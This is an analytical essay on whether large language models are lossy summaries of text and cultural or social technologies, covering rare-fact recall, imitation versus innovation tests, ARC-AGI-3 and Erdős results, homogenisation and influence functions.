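The comparison between language models and lossy files was already popular when Farrell and his co-authors took it up. *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023), opens with a photocopier error. In 2013, workers at a German construction company copied the floor plan of a house with three rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres. On the copy, all three rooms were labelled 14.13. To save space, the photocopier stored a single image for regions that looked alike, and it had treated the three labels as alike. Because the copy was sharp,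 the error was harder to notice than it would have been on a blurry one.

Chiang thinks a chatbot's "hallucinations", its confident false statements, are the same sort of error. He imagines someone who is about to lose the internet for good and has a server with one per cent of the space needed to store the web. A program that kept only statistical regularities could fit the web onto the server and answer questions with the gist of what had been there, but it would replace the missing ninety-nine per cent with plausible text of its own.

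The computer science blog Computational Complexity soon objected in *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023) that a chatbot doesn't need to recreate any particular page the way a JPEG recreates a particular picture. The existing encyclopedia article on a topic is one of many good articles that could be written. An ideal model would describe the whole set of good articles and then pick one at random. The blog compares this to taking the water out of orange juice and adding different water later.

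The objection holds for wording but not for facts. If a model explains gravity in new sentences, losing the old ones hardly matters, but a good new article about a university still has to give the same founding year as the others. A commenter on the blog similarly replied that Chiang's "original picture" is the knowledge in the text and the grammar of the language, not the exact sequence of characters. So how lossy a model is depends on what its users want to recover from it.

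Chiang also wrote that the comparison with lossy compression would no longer apply if models ever produced text good enough to train new models on. Developers now train small models on the output of larger ones, a practice known as distillation, which by his standard weakens the analogy somewhat. The analogy holds up better for facts, since a small model cannot learn an obscure date from a larger one that has lost it.

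### Why the rare cases suffer

Smoothing lets a language model answer prompts unlike any text it was trained on, but it also makes the model lose information. As Shalizi notes in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, smoothing implicitly determines which distinctions make no difference.

Consider 1,000 cases that a model can describe only with a single number. In 990 of them the true value is 10, and in the other 10 it is 20. The estimate that makes the total squared error smallest is the average:

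(990 × 10 + 10 × 20) / 1,000 = 10.1

This estimate is off by 0.1 for the many and by 9.9 for the few. Choosing 15 would give everyone an error of 5, but it would raise the total squared error from 990 to 25,000. The average error of the first estimate is about 0.2, so anyone who checked only that figure would conclude that the model was excellent.

Language models predict words, but fitting them by maximum likelihood has the same effect. If 990 contexts continue with one word and 10 with another, and the model cannot tell the contexts apart, the best-fitting prediction gives the rare word a probability of 1 per cent. This is accurate across all 1,000 contexts but badly wrong in the ten where the rare word belongs.

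The example is harsher than real models in two ways. First, statisticians often pool only partly, pulling the estimate for a small group towards the general average without merging the two. When the ten cases are noisy, this usually gives a better estimate than using them alone. Second, a model with room for two numbers could store both 10 and 20 if something in the data showed which group a case belonged to. Researchers can measure whether larger models do this.

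### What models retain

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random strings. Random strings contain no patterns, so a model can only learn to predict them by memorising them. As the researchers enlarged the dataset, each model memorised more of it until it reached a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter raised the average limit only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

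The figure is not constant, however. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the experiment on its own family of models and got about 0.8 bits. In both experiments, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

These results make it possible to apply the loss formula roughly to a model. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion parameters that takes up 32 gigabytes on disk and was trained on 7 terabytes of text. According to Chiang, the best program in a long-running contest had shrunk a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 115 megabytes without losing anything. If web text shrinks equally well, those 7 terabytes contain about 800 gigabytes of information. The trained model cannot hold more than the 32 gigabytes it occupies, so it has lost at least 96 per cent. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it would hold 3.6 gigabytes, less than half of one per cent of the information,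 which is roughly in line with Chiang's imaginary server.

Losing most of the detail can also be useful, though. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorise particular passages until they reach their capacity, then memorise less of each passage and start to learn general patterns. Chiang illustrates the same trade-off with a file of a million sums. The best way to compress it is to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator, which can also do sums that were never in the file.

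In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) studied a different loss, which happens inside the model as it processes a text. Let X be the text so far, Z the vectors the network computes from it, and Y the text that comes next. The best compression makes I(X;Z) − β × I(Y;Z) as small as possible, where I is the information two variables share and β sets how much weight to give information about Y. The vectors should keep whatever helps predict the next words and drop the rest.

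During the training of OLMo2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the vectors first gained information and then slowly lost information that did not help with prediction. Across six families of models, models closer to the theoretical limit did better on six benchmarks. These results show that the loss in a lossy summary can be measured, and that it is relative to a purpose. The information that helps predict the next word may not be what a user needs. The estimates rely mostly on single tokens, because long passages recur too rarely to count, so they do not show how well a model compresses a whole argument.

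### What happens to rare facts

In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, the Google researchers Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) write that most of the knowledge in web text appears only rarely. They add that existing evaluations obscure how models perform on this rare knowledge, much as the average error did in the example of the thousand cases.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested language models on rare facts with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The easiest questions cover subjects that are widely written about. The hardest include naming a little-cited computer scientist's field and one real paper, system, employer or co-author. Across 93 models whose sizes are public, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of correct answers rose linearly with the logarithm of size, which accounted for 91 per cent of the variation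 between models.

Larger models separate cases that smaller ones merge. Li gives an example from a hacking contest at his university. In May 2024, GPT-4o identified the contest but made up the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones. But accuracy grows with the logarithm of model size, so each equal gain requires multiplying the size again. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably answer questions about researchers with between 10 and 50 citations.

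Better training does not seem to help models remember rare facts much. Small models have been catching up with much larger predecessors on general tests, but Li found no statistically detectable improvement over time in how well models of the same size recall rare facts. He attributes this to models being able to compress a skill into a rule but having to store a fact such as a founding year.

Li dropped questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, judging them probably ambiguous. They may have been, but the filter also makes accuracy look more closely tied to model size than it would in an unfiltered set. The finding about time is less affected because it compares models of similar size.

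Rare facts can also get lost in a way that a test with one right answer per question will miss. For *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), researchers designed a test of whether models can recall the differing verified accounts of an obscure event without any documents in front of them. They note that leading models increasingly give the same standard answers to common questions. A model that remembers one account out of three would pass most earlier tests. (Whether this makes culture itself more uniform is a separate dispute.)

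### Where the parallel strains

Prices and grades are summaries that people use roughly as they come, whereas in post-training developers deliberately push a model away from the text it summarises. Li warns that refusals can hide tens of percentage points of knowledge in a heavily safety-trained model. That knowledge is still in the model, so "lossy" is the wrong word for it. But institutions also adjust some summaries deliberately. A carbon tax, for example, moves a price away from what trading alone would produce so that it reflects something trading leaves out.

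Timing is a more serious difference. When a flood closes a lithium mine, the price of lithium can rise the same day, but a model's parameters stay the same until the developer trains it again. Farrell and Shalizi acknowledge in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that the largest models are so expensive to train that developers update them only at long intervals. They add that the models behind advertising and social media feeds are cheaper and can change much faster, and that developers can quickly alter the hidden instructions given to a chatbot. Slow summaries are also familiar, since many countries hold a census only every ten years, and in this respect a language model is more like a census than a price.

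Traders also have an incentive to correct prices. A trader who knows that a price is too low can profit by buying, which pushes the price up. But someone who notices that a chatbot gives the wrong founding year for a museum gains nothing by reporting it, and a report would not change the model's parameters anyway.

A language model can now look things up. Chiang ends his essay by asking what use a blurry copy is to people who still have the original. A chatbot with a search tool has both, and can use the blurry copy to search the original. It can then recover much of the information lost in the parameters, whereas a miller with a grade certificate cannot search for the farms the wheat came from. But the model has to search at the right moment, and Farrell and Shalizi point out that it may give no signal that it is handling a kind of case it tends to get wrong. Researchers are working on such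 signals. Until they are reliable, a model may answer from memory where its memory is worst, and in a public agency its mistakes would fall on people with unusual cases.

### Whether the likeness is substantive

Lossiness alone establishes very little. Farrell and Shalizi say that coarse-grainings are lossy by definition, and that no scientific model, organism or artefact can represent its environment in full detail. A thermometer is lossy, and so is a person's memory of a conversation. Conklin and colleagues cite a long line of research that treats compression as the basis of human learning. If minds are lossy too, lossiness cannot show that language models belong with markets rather than with minds. It also doesn't count especially against AGI. Farrell and Shalizi are right that an AGI would lose information, and this is a good reply to anyone who promises perfect administration by machine,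 but human officials lose information as well.

Language models do resemble institutions in a narrower way. Grain grades mattered because strangers traded on them instead of looking at the wheat, and because the losses fell on particular people who could not easily tell what had happened. Most of this is also true of language models, but none of it is true of a thermometer's rounding. People increasingly read a model's answer instead of the documents behind it. The measurements show that errors are concentrated on obscure subjects, including obscure people, and the errors look as sharp as the false room sizes on the photocopied plan.

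These measurements do not identify a counterpart to the elevator owner, someone who profits from knowing where the summary is crude. Early candidates include the people Farrell and Shalizi mention who are already trying to plant material in training data so that models will favor them, which is roughly equivalent to mixing wheat up to the grade line. If that becomes a regular business, the comparison with Chicago will be much stronger than the shared word "lossy" alone can make it.

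## What cultural technology means, and whether models only transmit

Gopnik thinks language models mainly transmit knowledge between people who will never meet, which a summary can do even when it loses most of the detail. In a blog post, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes her essay "Stone Soup AI", which groups models with "writing, print, pictures, libraries, internet search engines, and Wikipedia". She calls all of these cultural technologies because they give people wide and effective access to information that other people have created.

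The essay's title comes from a folk tale in which travellers claim they can make soup from stones, and curious villagers add the carrots, onions and chicken that make it good. She also told the tale at a talk in Los Angeles, which the John Templeton Foundation reported. In her version, the villagers stand for the millions of people who wrote the text, labelled the data and rated the answers. She thinks most people who talk about AI have in mind the legend of the golem, a clay creature that comes to life and escapes its maker's control, and she prefers the soup story.

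Gopnik's definition is loose enough to cover nearly anything that stores information, while Shalizi's is more precise. In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, he grants that every technology is cultural in one sense, because people have to teach it to each other. The knowledge passes from one mind to another through some outward form, such as speech, a diagram, a hand-made model or the movements of the teacher's hands. For him, a specifically cultural technology changes this process of transmission, as writing, printing and sound recording did.

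Steam power is not a cultural technology by this test. It changed where people lived and how they worked, and so changed their culture, but a weaver in a steam-powered mill could still teach an apprentice by showing him what to do. A steam-driven printing press combines both kinds of technology, because the press changes how ideas travel and the engine only makes it run faster.

The definition also leaves open how much a technology matters. Farrell and colleagues point out that steam and electricity had cultural effects without being cultural technologies, and that a new cultural technology such as Wikipedia may have only limited effects. Print, Gopnik's example of a cultural technology with enormous effects, helped start the Protestant Reformation and spread both Enlightenment ideas and obscene libels about Marie Antoinette.

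Language models clearly meet Shalizi's definition. Someone who asks a chatbot how to prune an apple tree gets advice that came from gardeners, by a route that did not exist fifteen years ago. But a technology can change how knowledge travels and also produce new knowledge, so the definition doesn't settle whether models only transmit. Farrell and colleagues conclude that large models are cultural and social technologies, "no more" than that but no less. The "no more" is the part of this claim that new evidence could refute.

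### Card catalogues and Barzun's "intellect"

A library's paper card catalogue put people in touch with other people's work, and Shalizi thinks language models do the same. Fearing that the models will become uncontrollable intelligences makes about as much sense to him as having nightmares about card catalogues going feral.

The comparison with catalogues is good on what models are made from and weaker on how people use them. A catalogue card gives an author, title and shelf number so that the reader can find the book, whereas people often read a chatbot's answer instead of the book. Chatbots also produce text that nobody wrote, which catalogues do not. Farrell and colleagues accept this second difference, and say that models reorganise what they summarise in a way that catalogues and search engines do not. Shalizi adds that few people have used devices that draw samples from complicated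 distributions, and that role-playing games may be the most common place to encounter one.

Shalizi describes what the models hold using a distinction from *The House of Intellect* (1959) by the historian Jacques Barzun. For Barzun, intelligence belongs to individuals and dies with them unless they put it into some lasting form. Intellect is intelligence that a community has stored up as habits, symbols and chains of reasoning. His example is the alphabet. Inventing it took a succession of intelligent acts. Millions of people who could never have invented it have learned it, while Charlemagne, who was certainly intelligent, did not. Shalizi thinks that large models have learned nearly all of the formulas, templates and stereotypes in written culture, and will therefore supply stored intellect rather than creative intelligence.

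Shalizi doesn't mean this as an insult, because formulas are useful. Scientific papers in the same field follow nearly the same plan, so a reader who only wants to know which reagents the researchers used can find them in seconds. But people normally learn such formulas by reading many examples and then trying to write their own. He remarks that the point of those attempts was more to absorb the forms than to have the finished pieces. A student who gets a model to write the essay misses that practice.

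Barzun also wrote that only those with intelligence could rebuild intellect if it were destroyed. If so, a machine that holds all of the intellect without any intelligence could pass culture on indefinitely but never add to it.

### Imitation and innovation

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) examine this claim in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*. They separate two kinds of mental process. In one, people pass on a representation faithfully whether or not it is true. Children do this when they "overimitate", copying every step of a demonstration, even those that plainly have nothing to do with the result. In the other, people seek truth by perceiving the world, acting on it and revising their beliefs when the result surprises them. Culture needs both, because imitation saves each person from rediscovering everything, but there would be nothing to imitate if nobody discovered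 anything.

Imitation can still produce something new. Someone who knows that a two-foot ladder reaches one shelf can work out that a taller ladder will reach a higher one. Yiu and colleagues call this interpolation, the use of existing knowledge within its known range. Innovation means extrapolating, or making inferences beyond the information already acquired. They argue that nothing in the training of a language model aims at truth, so they think the word "hallucination" is misleading, since it implies that the system could otherwise tell true representations from false ones.

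Shalizi calls this general position Gopnikism. Farrell (2025), in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, says that on this view models "swim in the ocean of human-produced text" and have no direct contact with the world that the text is about. He compares it with other views of models as cultural. Structuralists, such as Leif Weatherby in his book *Language Machines*, hold that the most important properties of language do not depend on its relation to the world. They see no sharp line between discovering and transmitting, and little need for one. Another school, which includes the cognitive scientist Murray Shanahan, describes a model as playing roles from a huge stock of characters, with no true self underneath. Gopnikism is the easiest of these views to test, because a discovery by a model would count against it but would count little against the other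 two.

### The teapot and the blicket detector

Yiu and colleagues first tested this with tools. Participants read or watched a problem in which the usual tool was missing, for example drawing a circle without a compass. They then chose among three objects. One was similar to the missing tool but useless for the task (a ruler), one looked different but would work (a teapot with a round base), and one was irrelevant (a stove). In a control task, participants chose which of the same objects went best with the usual tool. The expected answer was the ruler.

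The human participants were 42 children aged 3 to 7 and 30 adults. The researchers gave the same text to five language models, presenting each problem six times to cover every order of the three options.

| Participant | Chose the associated object when asked what "goes best" (%) | Chose the object that would work (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 3–7 | 88.4 | 85.2 |
| Adults | 84.9 | 95.7 |
| GPT-4 | 83.3 | 75.9 |
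| gpt-3.5-turbo | 73.1 | 58.9 |
| Claude | 69.9 | 58.2 |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8 | 45.7 |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9 | 8.9 |

Guessing would be right a third of the time. The oldest OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, did far worse on problems that needed a new use for an object, presumably because it strongly favored the associated object. One would expect this of a system that had learned which words occur together.

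GPT-4, the best model of 2023, trailed the adults by about 20 percentage points, well outside the margin of error. It trailed the children by only 9 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 5, based on the standard errors that Yiu and colleagues report (3.2 points for the children and 4.3 for GPT-4). GPT-4 was therefore not clearly worse than a young child at this task. The researchers could not tell whether it outperformed the other models because of its training on images or because of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

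Their other experiments used a "blicket detector", a virtual machine that lights up and plays music when someone puts the right block, or sometimes the right combination of blocks, on it. The machine and the word "blicket" are made up, so nobody can solve the problem from memory. Four-year-olds who played freely with the machine worked out which blocks were blickets. The researchers then described the children's trials in words to ChatGPT and to Google's PaLM and LaMDA, and asked questions such as whether the red block was a blicket. The models did not find the right rule.

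The models were at a disadvantage here because they only read about trials that children had chosen, while the children could try whatever they were unsure of. The researchers also found that some models cited the team's earlier blicket articles as the source of their answers, which is a clear example of transmission.

The logic of these tests has a problem that matters more than the old scores. Yiu and colleagues say that if a model trained only on the statistics of language can do something, this suggests that people could learn to do it by imitation. On this reasoning, a model's success shows that the task needed less innovation than people had thought, never that the model innovates. This is a sensible way to study what children must learn from the world, which was the researchers' stated purpose, but it cannot also be evidence that models only imitate. The reasoning applies only to models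 trained on text alone. The researchers said in 2023 that other AI systems, such as ones that learn by acting and building a model of their surroundings, may come closer to seeking truth.

### Unfamiliar games

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions meant to measure general intelligence, released a test that resembles a much harder blicket detector. The paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes a set of small computer games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and has to work out the goal by playing. The designers avoided words, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go". They also rejected games that were too much alike. If one program could solve two games and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, they treated the games as probably too similar.

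Scoring depends on how many moves the player needs. If *h* is the number of moves a typical successful human took on a level, and *a* is the number the AI took, the AI's score for the level is

(h / a)²

with a cap slightly above the human level. A model that takes twice as many moves as the human gets 25 per cent. Later levels count for more than earlier ones, and the foundation stops a model that uses five times the human number, so a completed level earns at least 4 per cent. The best model at release, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent overall, so it was completing little beyond the easy opening levels. Humans, according to the foundation, can solve all of the games. More exactly, at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it.

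These results fit Gopnikism very well, but they held for less than six months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September Astra, a new OpenAI model, scored 62.7 per cent on the foundation's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. This harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. On a second harness, which also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, Astra scored 99.9 per cent and used fewer moves than the median human on 96 per cent of levels.

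Only Astra's 62.7 can fairly be compared with earlier models' scores. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises many reports, including its own, for comparing Astra's 99.9 with the 7.8 per cent that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the Standard harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown how much difference the harness makes. In it, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first. The choice of harness matters less for deciding whether models only transmit than for comparing companies, because on either harness Astra had to find out by experiment how an unfamiliar world worked.

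Astra's play is hard to explain as transmission. It invented a shorthand for each game's objects and rules and used it to plan. When ARC Prize gave it a place to run code, it wrote a program for one maze game that compared its predictions with what happened. Before the launch, ARC Prize had guessed that even an AI that solved the games would need many more moves than a person. It now says this holds only for brute-force methods.

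A model might do well on ARC-AGI-3 because its developer generated thousands of similar puzzles and trained it on them. The foundation believes this happened, "either incidentally or intentionally", with two earlier versions of its test. It is harder to do with ARC-AGI-3, because the private games are deliberately unlike the public ones. Even if a developer did it, the model would have learned the skill by acting in invented worlds and seeing the results, not from human culture.

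One finding in the foundation's paper supports Gopnik. In March 2026 the latest base models, which do no extended reasoning before they answer, still did poorly even on ARC-AGI-1, a set of static puzzles from 2019. If this is right, large amounts of text alone do not produce the ability to handle new problems, as Yiu and colleagues said. Developers got further by adding reasoning and by training on tasks with checkable answers. But people now use systems with those additions, and Farrell and colleagues' "no more" is a claim about those systems.

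### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics offers a stricter test, because a model cannot pass on a proof that nobody has found. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom keeps a catalogue of them online. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten that were still unsolved (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Bloom replied that the model had found existing solutions in the literature that he had not known about.

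The evidence from 2026 is different. The research organisation Epoch AI asked Bloom to choose the open problems that he thought were both important and difficult, and he picked 68 (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

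Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and four other leading models solved none. One of Astra's solutions was a counterexample that took 15 hours and $218. Astra solved three more problems in further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, which gave Epoch five solutions after it had spent over $220,000. Not all of these solutions were luck, since Astra solved one of the problems in all six of its attempts. But 172 attempts on most of the other problems produced no solutions, and Epoch describes such breakthroughs as "real but still fairly uncommon".

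The count has since risen. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October. That total includes solutions found with or without AI, but many came from the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. No model Epoch had evaluated by then had a published knowledge cutoff later than June 2026, which is before the first of these solutions, so the models could not have learned them from their training text. The models also worked offline, with a library of mathematics papers dated no later than 2022.

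Lean can check that a proof is correct, but not whether the result matters or whether the formal statement matches the original question. SiliconANGLE makes this point about ten results that OpenAI announced for Astra in August, none of which had been peer reviewed. Epoch's test handles both problems better, because Bloom chose the problems for their interest and checked the formal statements that Epoch had to write itself.

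A Gopnikist could answer that these proofs recombine existing mathematics, so they are still interpolation. Quanta Magazine describes an AI proof that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and says that related techniques solved other important problems within days. All the ingredients of the proof already existed, and Farrell and colleagues predicted something like it when they wrote that large models might find unprecedented connections between fields. But much of mathematicians' work is also connecting fields, and if that counts as innovation when a person does it, it should count when a machine does. Comparing the model to a card catalogue also cannot explain how the new idea passed from the model to human mathematicians, who could then build on it.

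When a model works in Lean, Lean plays the part of the world. The model tries a step and learns whether it is valid, and that answer was not in anyone's writing. This is close to what Yiu and colleagues mean by a truth-seeking process, although it involves no perception. The ARC paper gives a related explanation, which is that reasoning models can automate tasks in fields where they have enough background knowledge and where something can check exactly whether an answer is correct. Mathematics and programming fit this description, but Gopnik's claim about models and discovery remains much stronger in fields that do not, such as raising children or surveying coral reefs.

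### What would change Gopnik's mind

At the Los Angeles talk, some months before Astra's results, Gopnik said that four-year-olds are very good at thinking of something new, and added, "Grownups, not so good. Large models, terrible." She must be basing this ranking on other studies, since adults did better than children in the tool experiment. When someone later asked what would make her revise her view of current systems, she said that a system able to "explore the actual external world autonomously", and to change what it thought as a result, would be more like the intelligence of a two-year-old.

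Astra meets part of this condition. It explored the games without instructions and revised its notes when a prediction failed. But a grid of coloured cells with fixed rules is very different from the actual external world, and ARC Prize says that the games do not represent the open-endedness of real life and that it is not claiming Astra is an AGI. What Astra learned in a game also stayed in its notes and did not change the model's parameters, whereas a two-year-old who discovers that a tower of blocks falls over will still know it next week. Mathematics does not meet the condition as she worded it, because proofs do not require observing the external world.

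She also set a higher standard in a Berkeley lecture of November 2025, which UC Berkeley News (2026) published as a podcast. She said that a system with the same kind of intelligence as humans would have to develop over time and have others to care for it. Astra does not come close to this. She set both conditions before September, so she did not choose them in response to the scores.

Her July 2026 article in The Humanist Review, *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, also came too early to consider them. It uses the golem, the stone soup and a third story about a digital child to explain what AI still cannot do. The latest entry about large models on her website's list of theoretical papers, *Alison Gopnik Theory and Review Papers*, is the 2025 *Science* article. By the condition she stated, the games should carry some weight, and a robot that retained what it learned from its own experiments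 would carry much more.

### Whether models make culture more uniform

None of this affects the other half of Gopnikism, which is about what happens to culture when so much of it passes through the same few models. Farrell and colleagues set out two forecasts, each with a precedent from the nineteenth or twentieth century. The sociologist Max Weber feared that markets and bureaucracies would make life deadeningly uniform. John Stuart Mill expected trade to expose people to other ways of living and make them less inclined to fight.

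The case for uniformity rests partly on the weakness of models in rare cases. But a model that reproduced the distribution of its training text perfectly would reproduce the variety in that text as well. Much of the pressure comes from the way models choose their words. Developers can adjust a setting called temperature, *T*, which turns each option's original probability *p* into one proportional to

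p^(1/T)

At a temperature of 1, the model keeps the proportions it learned. Lower temperatures favour whatever was already most likely. Suppose that writers give three explanations of an event, in proportions of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. At a temperature of 0.5, the model squares each figure and rescales, which gives about 78, 20 and 2 per cent. If people copied the model's answers, and a new model trained on their writing used the same setting, the proportions would become roughly 94, 6 and less than 0.1 per cent. At a temperature of 0, which Yiu and colleagues used to get consistent answers, the model always gives the most common explanation, so the other two disappear in the first round.

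Real culture won't change this quickly, since people go on reading other things and disagreeing with what they read. But Farrell's essay on cultural technologies describes two scholars' argument that readers may not notice when a machine's answer is too pat. People are fairly good at spotting someone who is trying to deceive them, but a model has no such intention. Its wrong guesses are by design the most plausible ones, while the truth is often stranger. The scholars call the possible result "modal drift", a growing gap between what sounds true to people and what is true.

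The case for diversity depends on people building something other than a helpful assistant. Farrell and colleagues suggest having models with different perspectives debate each other, or using models to find unbridged gaps between fields of expertise. The mathematical proof that borrowed from an unexpected field is an early sign that models can connect fields in this way. The literary scholar Ted Underwood, whom Farrell quotes, hopes that models trained on different genres, languages and historical periods could serve as reference points for exploring untried cultural possibilities. But most people use models as assistants, and Farrell and colleagues say that developers have mostly trained these to "regurgitate routine information". Given how people now build and use models, Weber's worry seems better founded than the case for diversity.

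Training a model on its own output wiped out the minority views in the example above, but it need not make everything alike. In a footnote, Shalizi describes a hobbyist who built a model to draw pictures of an invented fantasy world, with a large artificial vocabulary for its style and content. The hobbyist now trains it almost entirely on pictures that earlier versions made. Shalizi calls it nearly the only artistically interesting AI image-making he has seen.

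## What social technology means

Farrell and colleagues call large models social technologies as well as cultural ones, and Farrell and Shalizi have since focused mostly on the social side. They define a social technology as a systematic means of reorganising relations among people, a definition they take from the Swedish sociologist Göran Therborn. In the 1970s, Therborn used the term in comparing feudal, capitalist and socialist states, to describe the techniques by which officials handle tasks, train staff and use resources. For him these techniques included relations of command and obedience, and their form depended on which class ruled. Farrell and Shalizi leave out the class theory but keep the idea that a way of organising people can be a technology.

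By this definition, a cotton mill's shift system is a social technology because it determines who works beside whom, at what hours and under whose orders, but the mill's steam engine is not. A social technology must also be systematic, so a marriage bureau with a card index counts, but a friend who introduces two people at a party does not.

### Simon's index cards

Farrell and colleagues describe large models as a new variant of what Herbert Simon called the "artificial systems of human society". Simon used "artificial" to mean made by people for some purpose, so the word applies to a ministry as much as to a computer program.

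Simon and his colleague Allen Newell also preferred the name "complex information processing" to "artificial intelligence". In 1956 they described a complex process as a very large number of very different subprocesses, none of them central. Each may be simple, and the complexity comes from the pattern in which they operate. Many of them only determine when others will run. This description fits a program, but it also fits a tax office. In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi points out that the components can be machines, people or a mixture, and that Simon had trained as a political scientist and helped run the Marshall Plan.

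Newell and Simon's first program, the Logic Theorist, proved theorems in logic. The computer they had ordered was late, so they ran the program on people. One evening in January 1956, Simon's wife, his three children (aged nine, eleven and thirteen) and some graduate students gathered in a university building in Pittsburgh. Each was given an index card with either the rules for one subroutine or part of the program's memory, such as the axioms of logic. They followed their instructions whenever the person acting as the routine one level up called on them. They proved the theorems, though Simon compared them to the slave boy in Plato's *Meno*, whom Socrates leads step by step through a geometry problem.

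Shalizi calls this the "primal scene of AI", in which an onlooker cannot tell the social organisation from the information-processing system. It is good evidence that the same procedure can run on people or on a machine, but it doesn't follow that the machine version is still a social organisation. Once the Logic Theorist ran on a computer, it no longer needed the children or the students, so it no longer organised anybody. A language model also runs on a computer, so anyone who calls it a social technology has to say which people it connects.

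### The job-application letter

Farrell and Shalizi argue that a model creates a relation between its user and the people who wrote its training text. Their example is a job application. Suppose a man who wants to become a warehouse supervisor gives a chatbot three facts about himself and asks for a letter. The letter names the job, connects his experience to the wording of the advertisement and ends with a line about looking forward to an interview. He supplied the facts, but the order, tone and stock phrases come from hundreds or thousands of people who wrote such letters before him.

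People who wrote other kinds of letters or job-hunting handbooks also contributed, though more weakly, as did the workers who rated the model's answers during post-training. If those workers tended to mark down boasting, the letter will be modest. Shalizi adds that some of them may be using bots, which would put another machine between the applicant and the people who contributed to the letter. Someone who asks a model for help with code has a similar relation to the programmers who used to post answers on the website Stack Overflow.

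An applicant who copies a letter from a handbook also depends on a stranger, but he knows the stranger's name, and the letter was written to be copied. A chatbot's user sees only the machine. Farrell and Shalizi reply that modern life is full of such dependence on people we don't see, as when someone buys a loaf without thinking of the miller.

The word "relation" may be too broad here. Anyone who ends a letter with "yours faithfully" depends on earlier letter writers, even without a machine. If a model only links its users to earlier writers, it adds nothing especially social to what language does already. The letter's effects on living people are a better case. Without the chatbot, the applicant might have asked his cousin or a careers adviser. The employer used to learn something from a well-made letter because it took trouble to write. If every applicant can produce one, she will have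 to rely on interviews or on people she knows. These changes are plausible rather than documented, but they are changes in relations among people, which is what Therborn's definition requires.

### Tracing a sentence to its authors

The link to the authors can at least be measured in principle. Shalizi says that people with the right access can "trace and quantify" it with influence functions, which estimate how much one training document shifted a particular output. The obvious way to find out is to train the model again without the document, but nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents. Influence functions replace the retraining with a calculation:

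influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ is the full set of the trained model's parameters, and z is one training document. L(z, θ) is the loss on that document, which measures how badly the model predicts its text. The output under study, f(θ), has to be a number, such as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the letter's opening sentence. The gradient, ∇, is a list of how fast a quantity changes as each parameter changes, and ᵀ turns a list on its side so that multiplying it by another list gives a single number. H, the Hessian, is a table of the second derivatives of the average loss over all the training documents. It records how steeply the loss rises when the parameters move away from their trained values, and H⁻¹ is its inverse.

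The formula follows from the state of the model at the end of training, when the average loss is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Giving z a little extra weight, ε, adds ε∇L(z, θ) to the gradient. To bring the gradient back to zero, the parameters have to move by −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ), so they move least in the directions where the average loss curves most sharply. Multiplying by ∇f(θ) converts this movement into a change in the output. Removing one of n documents is the same as setting ε to −1/n.

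The thousand cases from the discussion of lossy summaries, 990 with the value 10 and 10 with the value 20, provide a check on the formula. The model is a single number, θ = 10.1. With a loss of ½(θ − z)², H is 1, and if f is the estimate itself, the influence of a case is z − θ, which is 9.9 for a case of 20 and −0.1 for a case of 10. The formula predicts that dropping one case of 20 will lower the estimate by 9.9/1,000, or 0.0099. Averaging the remaining 999 cases gives 10.0901, a drop of 0.0099.

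For a large language model, H has as many rows and columns as there are parameters, and nobody can compute it in full. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues, working with Anthropic, replaced it with products of much smaller tables. *TiKMiX* (2025), a paper on choosing training data, credits them with making the method work on models of 50 billion parameters. Grosse and colleagues reported that in larger models the influential documents were related to the output in more abstract ways. But influence fell almost to zero when a document gave the key phrases in the opposite order, which suggests that much of the match still depended on wording.

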